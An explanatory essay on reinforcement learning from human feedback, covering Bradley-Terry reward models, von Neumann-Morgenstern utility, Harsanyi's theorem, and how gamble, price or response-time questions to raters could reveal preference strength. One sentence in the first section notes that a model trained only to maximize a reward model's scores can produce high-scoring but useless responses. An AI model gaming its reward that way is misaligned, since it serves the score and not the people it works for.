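# Eliciting human feedback on gambles over AI responses and on agent actions with uncertain outcomes

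## Comparisons, gambles and Harsanyi's theorem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot define with a rule, such as the kindness of a condolence letter. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the system to produce responses like the ones people choose.

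Almost all of this data compares one finished response with another. Economists and decision theorists have long measured how strongly someone prefers one thing to another by asking questions in which at least one option is a gamble, meaning a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities (often called a "lottery" or "prospect"). For a chatbot, the question might be whether a person would rather have a particular response for sure, or a 70% chance of a better one and a 30% chance of a worse one. Such questions also suit AI agents, which act through software as well as answer questions, because an action such as clearing out old files may turn out well or badly.

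### How comparisons become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores each response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is now part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score.

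The people who give feedback never supply that score. Developers infer it from choices by means of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends on the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 raises the chance to 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

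Training infers the scores from people's choices. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model in small steps to reduce the average loss. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.

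Nobody has told the developers how much better A is. They infer the size of that difference from how often people disagree, assuming that disagreement follows this curve. If all 100 people had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and the comparisons alone would put no upper limit on the gap. Some developers do ask how strong a preference is. People who compared responses for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes in his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

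### Expected reward, and what a ranking leaves out

The last step of RLHF uses the scores in a different way. A language model has no single fixed response to a prompt. It gives probabilities to a great many possible responses and draws one of them. Writing $\pi$ for the model under training, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, developers look for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

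The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of the scores weighted by each response's probability. The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained only to maximize the reward model's scores can end up producing high-scoring responses that are useful to no one.

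Comparing language models by their average reward requires more information than a ranking of responses. Suppose a user asks whether a common painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. Response A is correct and specific, response B tells her to ask a pharmacist, and response C is confident and wrong. Everyone ranks A above B and B above C. One version of the model always produces B, while a second produces A 80% of the time and C the other 20%. If A has a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, the second version has an expected reward of 0.8. The first version therefore scores higher than the second if B's reward is 0.9 but lower if it is 0.5, even though the ranking of the three responses is the same in both cases.

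Ordinal information is only the ranking of the options. Cardinal information also includes the ratios of the differences between them, such as whether the step from C up to B is twice as large as the step from B up to A. The philosopher Greaves draws this distinction in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She says decision theory's outstanding achievement was to show how an ordering alone can yield a cardinal scale, as long as it covers gambles as well as sure outcomes.

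### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

That result goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They began with one person's preferences over gambles, counting a sure outcome as a gamble with a single outcome of probability 1. Their theory has several equivalent sets of axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a set of four:

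- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the person finds at least one of them as good as the other.
- Transitivity. If she finds a first gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Independence. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers.
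- Continuity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

Our user prefers B for sure to an even gamble between A and C. Suppose that she will now receive her pick only if a coin lands tails, and will receive some fourth response if it lands heads. By independence she should still pick B, since her choice makes no difference to what she receives on heads. Continuity implies that, however terrible C is, she would run a small enough risk of it to get A instead of B, which people sometimes find hard to accept.

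A further assumption, besides the four axioms, is that a person treats a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there are numbers $u$, her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility:

$$EU = p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + \dots + p_n u_n$$

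Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an argument about fruit to show that the averaging in expected utility comes from the ordinary arithmetic of probability, and the argument applies equally to responses. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst. The axioms imply that any outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between A and C. We can therefore replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble between A and C. Multiplying out the probabilities then gives one overall chance of A, with C otherwise. The person prefers a higher chance of A, and that overall chance is the probability-weighted average of the chances she assigned to the separate outcomes.

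The three responses about the painkiller show how little is needed to place the middle one. Set $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$. Vary the chance of A in a gamble between A and C until the user finds the gamble exactly as good as B for sure, and say that this happens at 70%. Then

$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

This single indifference fixes the utility of B, so the step from C to B (0.7) is seven thirds the size of the step from B to A (0.3). B would be near the top of the scale if she had needed a 95% chance of A to give up the pharmacist answer, and near the bottom if 10% had been enough.

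Utilities can also be above 1 or below 0. If she finds A as good as an 80% chance of a better response D and a 20% chance of C, then D has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If she finds C as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of a much worse response E, then 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × $u(E)$, and E has a utility of −9.

The choice of 1 and 0 for A and C was arbitrary. With 100 and 20 instead, the same indifference gives B a utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. The steps from C to B and from B to A are then 56 and 24, still in the ratio of seven to three. In general, one can multiply all the utilities by a positive number $a$ and add any number $b$ without changing the order of the gambles. Because the probabilities in a gamble sum to 1, every expected utility $EU$ becomes $a \cdot EU + b$. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in their zero point and the size of a degree.

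Other changes to the utilities can alter the implied preferences between gambles, even when they preserve the ranking of the responses. For example, squaring the utilities of A, B and C changes them from 1, 0.7 and 0 to 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the three responses in the same order. But on the squared scale, a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.6, which is higher than B's 0.49. The user actually prefers B to this gamble, as the original scale implies, with 0.7 for B and 0.6 for the gamble. Because both scales rank the responses the same way, comparisons between sure responses cannot distinguish them.

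Lambert says in his lecture that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting a single number to preferences, but he thinks hardly any of the theorem's conditions hold for the people who give the feedback.

### Harsanyi's theorem

All of this concerns one person, and a reward model learns from many. The economist John Harsanyi asked how the preferences of separate people should combine into a ranking for society as a whole, and Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached an answer from assumptions that look modest. There are three:

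1. Each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's ranking of the same gambles satisfies those axioms too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent between them.

From these it follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For $n$ people, and leaving aside an arbitrary constant,

$$W = a_1 U_1 + a_2 U_2 + \dots + a_n U_n$$

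As stated, the unanimity premise allows weights to be zero or negative. A stronger version makes every weight positive by requiring society to prefer the first of two gambles if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955 and suggested the stronger one in a footnote. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) adopted the stronger version and added a requirement that society treat individuals symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. His original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but Border, Selinger and Hammond have each since proved the result.

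A case with two people, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, shows why a sum comes out. Put the worst outcome for Ann and the worst outcome for Bob at zero on their own scales. Write $W(a, b)$ for social utility when Ann's utility is $a$ and Bob's is $b$, with $W(0, 0) = 0$. Now consider two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, and tails gives both of them zero. In the other, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob zero, and tails gives Ann zero and Bob $b$. Ann has an even chance of $a$ under either toss, and Bob has an even chance of $b$, so neither of them minds which toss takes place. By unanimity, society does not mind either. Since society's ranking follows expected utility,

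$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(a,b) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(a,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,b)$$

and therefore $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$. When Bob gets zero whatever happens, only Ann has a stake, and society's ranking of gambles has to match hers. That makes $W(a,0)$ equal to Ann's utility times some constant, and the same goes for Bob. Those constants are the weights.

Someone who cares about equality may object here, because the second coin toss is certain to leave one person badly off while the other does well. Greaves mentions this as one reason philosophers have rejected the unanimity premise.

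Even if one accepts its premises, Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being, as Greaves acknowledges, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged. Answers to questions about gambles can show that one step on Ann's scale is twice as large as another, but not that it is twice as large as a step on Bob's. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark went further and denied that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility need measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have misrepresented it.

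*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem holds only if the individuals and society all use the same probabilities, and fails if preferences rest on each person's own estimates. A question meets this condition if it states the probabilities and people accept them, but a question about an agent's action may not, because each person guesses privately at what might go wrong.

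*The Sign Estimator* (2025), an RLHF paper about users who want different things from the same language model, cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using the sum of users' utilities as the social objective. The users correspond to the individuals in the theorem, and the reward model corresponds to society's ranking.

Yet each of Harsanyi's premises concerns preferences over gambles, and an ordinary comparison dataset contains no gambles. Comparisons of sure responses can show whether a person's choices run in a circle, which violates transitivity, but they cannot test independence or continuity, which are conditions on mixtures that the person never sees. Unanimity over sure outcomes also does not imply that society should add utilities together. A society that multiplied Ann's utility by Bob's, with both above zero, would also favour any change that made one of them better off and neither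 worse off, and only the coin tosses rule out this alternative.

A developer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore needs to know what answers about gambles would add to a reward model trained on comparisons, and whether those answers would fit the theorem's assumptions. Answers about gambles could show, for example, how people trade a better response to one prompt against a worse response to another, which *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) identifies as missing from ordinal data.

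## Deciding whether gambles are needed

Suppose two people, Maya and Tom, rate the three responses to the painkiller question. Both rank the correct answer A above the cautious B, and B above the harmful C, so a developer who shows them pairs of finished responses gets the same answers from both. But if each person's scale runs from 0 for C to 1 for A, Maya puts B at 0.9 and Tom puts it at 0.5.

The developer has to choose between the same two policies as before. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its responses. Maya does better if the model always gives B, while Tom does better if it gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. That mixture is worth 0.8 on either person's scale.

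The developer can distinguish Maya from Tom with one question, which asks whether they would rather have B for sure or a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Maya takes B and Tom takes the gamble. Any chance of A between 50% and 90% would also have separated them. At 95% both would gamble, and at 40% both would take B, so the developer would have learned nothing about how they differ.

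That one question is enough if the developer can give Maya and Tom different policies, but choosing a single policy for both takes more information. Suppose the developer adds up their utilities with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem would allow, and assumes that the difference between C and A matters equally to both. B then averages 0.7, and the mixture scores higher. If their values for B had been 0.95 and 0.75, they would have answered the gamble question the same way, but the average of 0.85 would have favoured B. The sum depends on how much each person values B, which takes several questions to find out.

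### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Collecting more comparisons of outcomes does not help if people answer without error. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a very similar case in a proof. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5, so the safe action is better. In both cases, someone comparing the outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so even infinitely many such comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards.

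Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this problem extends. They considered an agent that earns a reward at each step it takes through an environment. A trajectory is one whole course of behaviour, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. In this setup, people judge trajectories and fragments by their total reward, with later rewards discounted. For each kind of judgment, Skalse and colleagues asked which reward functions would still fit an unlimited amount of data.

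| Judgments | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The unit, and in some environments the size of every reward, as long as the order of the rewards and the zero stay the same |
| Comparisons of fragments with Boltzmann noise | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories with Boltzmann noise | A constant added to every total, and the timing of rewards within a trajectory |
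| Preferences over gambles on whole trajectories | The same constant and timing, and also the unit |

No kind of judgment can determine the rewards for steps that the agent could never take, either. "Timing" means that a developer could slightly raise the reward for an early step and lower a later reward to offset it, without changing how the total rewards compare. Boltzmann noise is the Bradley-Terry assumption applied to total rewards.

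Theorem 3.12, on gambles, applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern result to trajectories. Any ambiguity that remains after people judge gambles does not affect which policy is best in the environment where they gave their judgments.

How much we can learn from error-free comparisons of fragments depends on the environment. A fragment's total is a sum, so if a person finds three small successes in a row exactly as good as one large one, we learn something about their relative sizes. Some environments offer enough such comparisons to fix all the ratios, but others offer none, as when a chatbot gives a single response and receives a single score. For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues proved only that they leave at least as much undetermined as gambles do.

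Noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than either error-free comparisons or gambles do. If the table covered everything that matters, nobody would need to ask about gambles, because real people's comparisons are noisy and developers already have millions of them.

### Cardinal information from noise

Imagine that Maya and Tom judge the same pairs many times and sometimes make mistakes. Under Boltzmann noise, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that a person picks A over B are $k$ times the difference in utility, where $k$ is larger for a more consistent judge. If $k = 4$, Maya picks A over B 59.9% of the time and B over C 97.3% of the time, while Tom picks the better response 88.1% of the time in both pairs. A developer can work backwards from these frequencies to each person's utilities without asking about gambles. Maya's log-odds are 0.4 and 3.6, so the step from C to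 B is nine times the step from B to A, and B's utility is 0.9 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Tom's log-odds are both 2, so his utility for B is 0.5.

This calculation uses the logistic curve at every step. Suppose that Maya's choice frequencies are the same but her slips follow a different curve:

| Distribution of the noise | Implied value of B | Predicted share choosing A over C |
|---|---|---|
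| Spread evenly over a fixed range | 0.83 | 100% |
| Normal | 0.89 | 98.5% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.90 | 98.2% |
| Cauchy, with many extreme slips | 0.97 | 97.4% |

A policy that gives A 85% of the time and C otherwise is worse than B if the noise is logistic and better than B if the noise is evenly spread. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, make the stronger claim that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about how the noise is distributed.

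The assumption can be weaker than the logistic curve because each curve makes a different prediction about the third pair, as the last column of the table shows. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves that if one unknown curve applies to every pair, and the responses are varied enough, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a common unit and a separate zero for each prompt. The step from C to A has to equal the sum of the other two steps, and a wrongly shaped curve eventually violates this. Checking this can take a lot of data. Telling the normal curve from the logistic one using only Maya's choices between A and C would take several thousand repetitions of that comparison.

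But real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the observed frequency is either 0 or 100% and sets no upper limit on the reward gap. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also notes this problem. The finite gaps in a trained reward model come from how the model generalises between similar responses and how long the developer trains it.

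A single curve also probably doesn't apply to every pair. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), using the model on annotators' choices requires assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and that these biases produce the same logistic noise for all prompts and responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops the last assumption. In his model, $k$ varies from pair to pair with how much attention people pay to the difference, and people may also lean towards one response for reasons such as its format. An even split can then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few people notice.

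Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better response in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these frequencies rank the middle response first, because its large win over the worst outweighs its narrow loss to the best. So uneven attention can distort the order of the estimated rewards as well as the sizes of the gaps between them. Xing also proved that if attention and leanings can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards fits the choice frequencies.

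He then looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Among 32 models and about 15,000 votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model can reproduce it, against 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win. As Xing acknowledges, it could also come from pooling different people and prompts. One score per model fits these votes quite well, but that doesn't guarantee that the gaps between scores measure how much people care about the differences.

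Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the real ones. If a developer builds comparisons by drawing the winner from a good source and the loser, independently, from a bad one, the predicted frequencies match the real ones exactly, and each response's score is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the good source is to produce it than the bad source. A phrase that the good source uses a hundred times as often therefore adds 4.6 to the score, even if people would barely mind its absence.

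*GOPO* (2026) trains a language model on the ranks of its rewards instead of their sizes, on the grounds that comparisons provide only ordinal information. This keeps arbitrary magnitudes from affecting training, but it cannot recover how strongly people prefer one response to another. With evenly spaced ranks, B would be halfway between A and C for Maya as well as for Tom.

Another approach is to record how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their average time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, and the time held far more information about the size of the difference than the choice did. But some people are slower than others, and long responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank*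 (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. In simulations, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. Response times are easy to collect and may be good enough to show that one preference is stronger than another, but they are a less direct guide to whether Maya would accept an 80% chance of A.

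### Trade-offs between prompts

Training that improves a model's answer to one prompt can make its answer to another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and skips the separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

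They argue that ordinal data gives a developer no basis for making these trade-offs. Their impossibility theorem proves that no algorithm that learns only which response is better for each prompt can always pick the most preferred model from those available. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one wants model 1 and the other wants model 2. They would label every comparison identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

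The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible preference, so an ordinal method may still choose well most of the time. It also assumes noiseless labels, so it doesn't cover developers who infer how much better one response is from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum address that approach with a separate example. Two responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements about the same size. Together with Xing's argument, this means that choice frequencies can overstate a trivial difference that everyone sees and understate a serious one that few people notice.

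Gambles about one prompt at a time would not solve this problem because each prompt would have its own scale from 0 to 1, so the developer needs a gamble that spans prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give a numerical version of their example in which the medical correction has a value of 100 and a smaller improvement elsewhere has a value of 0.2. Someone with those values would be indifferent between getting the small improvement for sure and a 0.2% chance of getting the medical correction. Questions about such a small chance are hard to answer, which is one reason to ask for a price instead.

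### Whether a price can replace a gamble

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. Five annotators saw pairs of responses, mostly to everyday chatbot prompts, and stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Stating the amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison. Some annotators instead rated each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer. Training then uses least squares instead of the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the difference between the two responses' rewards to the stated amount.

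On held-out pairs, the model trained on prices predicted the prices with a squared error 56% lower than the model trained by DPO on the choices alone. So the prices contained some signal, and the gaps that DPO infers from choices were a poor substitute for them. Training on prices should help to predict prices, though, and the result doesn't show whether prices measure what people want from a model. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the prices were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution and treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That argument is weak because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in the judgment of a given pair and doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary between pairs.

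Their three training experiments bear more directly on choosing a policy:

- In the first, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, which is few enough to judge the models as wholes. Training on prices favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.
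- The second used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Training on the exact gaps between its scores led to an average reward 50% higher than training on the order alone. Real people cannot supply gaps that precise, so this is closer to an upper limit.
- The third trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the human prices. It picked the preferred response about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when each comparison counted in proportion to its price (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on differences of style. Its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 5.9%, up from 3.8%.

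The first experiment is the most persuasive because people judged exactly what the method was meant to choose. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for the other two, and the Arena-Hard gain starts from a very low base. Still, the results suggest, as the theorem would lead us to expect, that strength of preference matters most when improvements compete.

Treating a price as a difference in utility requires assuming that utility is quasi-linear in money, an assumption Whitfill and Slocum state in a footnote. This means that a person's utility is the value of the response plus the money she has left, so $5 is always worth exactly five times as much as $1. The assumption is reasonable for small sums. It is less plausible when the improvement prevents serious harm, because how much people can offer then depends on their wealth. To make annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each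 person's prices by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real differences in how much people care. The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments were not very different.

The assumption is more demanding when gambles are involved. If money simply adds to von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a person must be indifferent between $50 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose Maya would pay $9 to replace C with B and another $1 to replace B with A. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, her prices put B at 0.9, so under this assumption she should accept a 92% chance of A and an 8% chance of C in place of B. If she dislikes taking risks with her health, she might refuse until the chance of A reached 97%. Her prices would then be a poor guide to which policy she wants, even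 though they accurately record what she would pay.

A price can therefore replace a gamble if the person's attitude to risk adds nothing to the values she reveals in money. Prices also provide a common unit across prompts, which is a practical advantage. But prices alone can't be used to test the assumption about risk, and they provide no evidence about the independence axiom, because no one sees a mixture of outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum did not ask the same people for prices and for choices between gambles, and they suggest lottery choices as future work. A developer who collects prices could add gamble questions about a small sample of the same responses and check whether the answers agree with the prices.

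### A test before asking

The answer to a gamble question is useful if it could change which policy the developer chooses. With three responses this is easy to work out. Let one policy give A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, and another give them with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$. The difference in expected utility is

$$(p_A-q_A) + (p_B-q_B)\,u(B)$$

Suppose one policy gives A 85% of the time, B 10% and C 5%, and another gives A 80%, B 10% and C 10%. The first policy is more likely to give the best response, A, and less likely to give the worst, C, so it is better whatever B's value is on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A. Economists call this stochastic dominance. The developer only needs to know how people rank the responses to choose between these policies, and can skip the gambles.

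Suppose a bold policy gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, while a careful one gives A 50%, B 48% and C 2%. The bold policy gives more excellent answers but also more harmful ones. The two policies have equal expected utility when the value of B is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The developer can then offer a choice between B for sure and a gamble with a 71% chance of A and a 29% chance of C. Maya takes B, so she is better off with the careful policy. Tom is better off with the bold one because he takes the gamble. With more than three responses, the developer has more values to find, but the test for dominance is the same. One policy dominates another if, for every response in the ranking, it is at least as likely to give something that good or better.

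Order is also enough if a developer generates several responses to a prompt and shows the user only the one with the highest score. It is not enough for ordinary RLHF, even with one prompt, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps some probability on every response. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If A, B and C start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.2, a model trained on Maya's utilities gives B 38% of the time, and one trained on Tom's gives it 8% of the time. Both models give C less than 1% of the time, so a developer may reasonably decide that the difference is too small to justify paying for feedback on gambles.

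Agents more often face choices where the gaps matter, because they often have to choose between an action that usually works but occasionally does great damage and one that is dependable but mediocre. Even then, the developer should first check what is already known about the middle outcome, B. If prices, response times and repeated comparisons all put B near 0.3 for nearly everyone, and the break-even value is 0.71, the sources would all have to be badly wrong for a gamble question to change the decision. If they put B anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the developer should ask the gamble question.

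## Writing a question that offers a gamble over responses

The question that distinguished Maya from Tom offered a choice between B for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. It didn't specify who would receive the response or how many times the draw would happen, so raters (the people who give feedback) may imagine different situations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists differing interpretations of the same question among the reasons feedback often fails to reflect what people want.

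### One draw or many users

"A 20% chance of C" might mean that one user will get one response, and nobody knows which. It might also mean that if 1,000 people ask about the painkiller, about 800 will get the correct answer and about 200 the harmful one. Each user's odds are the same in both cases, but a rater may choose the gamble in one and B in the other.

People often find a gamble over money more attractive when it is repeated. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would accept a series of 100 such bets. The chance of losing money over the series is less than 1 in 2,000. A rater who pictures 1,000 users may likewise stop thinking of the gamble as risky, because the share of correct answers is almost certain to be close to 80%.

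She may also react in the opposite way. Samuelson's colleague could offset his losses with his wins, but good advice to 800 users doesn't help the other 200. Harm that was only possible for one user is now almost certain to happen to someone. Redelmeier and Tversky reported in 1990 that physicians and students often decided differently for one patient than for a group of similar patients, but several later studies found no significant difference, possibly because people decide what is right for one patient and apply it to everyone.

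Even when a rater answers both versions the same way, the versions measure different things. A choice about one draw for one person reveals that person's utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem adds together. A choice about 1,000 users is a judgment about society that includes the rater's views on equality. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) separates the two by having the same respondents consider both gambles with their own lives and choices about inequality in society, using the same six states, from the best life down to death.

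A single draw could also determine which response every user gets. For example, a faulty update might have a 20% chance of giving C to all users. To rule out both this and the 1,000-user version, the question could say: "You will ask this once. The assistant will pick one response at random, using the chances shown, and you will receive only that one."

### Whose outcome it is

With that wording, the rater also has to imagine herself as the user. But few raters take blood-pressure tablets, and many prompts come from people who live very differently from the raters. If she answers on a user's behalf instead, her answer combines a guess about what the user values with her own caution about taking risks for someone else. This problem is more pressing when an AI agent acts for its user.

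For some prompts, the outcome mostly affects people other than the user. Someone who asks for fake restaurant reviews would put a convincing set at the top of the scale and a refusal at the bottom, while the restaurant's rivals and customers would reverse that order. The refusal has no single utility until the question specifies whose preferences count.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* interprets the preferences as those of the model's developer, which avoids the problem of combining different people's preferences. But its annotators stated what they personally would pay. A developer who wants judgments about which model to release should ask for them directly.

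Raters also need to know the likely consequences of each response. Response C wrongly says that the painkiller is safe, but not everyone who believes it will come to harm. If the question doesn't give the risk, raters will estimate it themselves, and two raters with the same values may answer differently. The developer can avoid this by stating, for example, that 1 in 50 people who follow C will need hospital treatment.

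### Choosing the anchors

The best and worst responses, A and C, anchor the scale. The choice of C affects how finely the question can measure the other responses. If C were a response that killed the user, a rater might demand a 99.9% chance of A before giving up B, and a 99.8% chance before giving up a slightly worse response. Almost every response would then have a utility near 1, and few people could reliably tell those chances apart. Some raters might refuse any gamble that included such a response, perhaps because they think an assistant must never give it. If a rater refuses at every probability, the question can't measure B's utility.

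Extreme anchors may also change how people respond to risk. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* raises the possibility that people are more cautious about a 50% chance of dying immediately than about a 50% chance of dying in a week, because the end of a scale feels different. It is usually better to use the worst response that the model gives with any regularity as C, and to ask about disasters separately.

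If a prompt has many responses, the developer can compare each with A and C, or with its neighbours in the ranking. The life-satisfaction study compared neighbours. If a person finds the middle of three states exactly as good as a gamble with a chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst, the gap in value between the worst and middle states is $p/(1-p)$ times the gap between the middle and best. Four such gambles link six states. Comparing neighbours keeps the stakes similar, but an error in one ratio affects every comparison that uses it. As a check, the study added four gambles between states further apart.

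Scales for different prompts need a further link. Suppose the developer has also placed some condolence letters on a scale from 0 for a curt one to 1 for a warm one. To compare a full step on that scale with the step from C to A, the developer can ask about two versions of the assistant. Version 1 writes the warm letter but answers the painkiller question with C. Version 2 writes the curt letter, but has a chance $q$ of answering with A and otherwise answers with C. If a rater finds the two versions equally good when $q$ is 5%, then

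$$u(\text{warm}) - u(\text{curt}) = 0.05 \times [u(A) - u(C)]$$

The developer should multiply all the letter utilities by 0.05 before combining the scales. A letter at 0.6 on its own scale is then only 0.03 better than the curt one. The zeros don't have to match. An appendix to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which model is best, but that every prompt must use the same unit.

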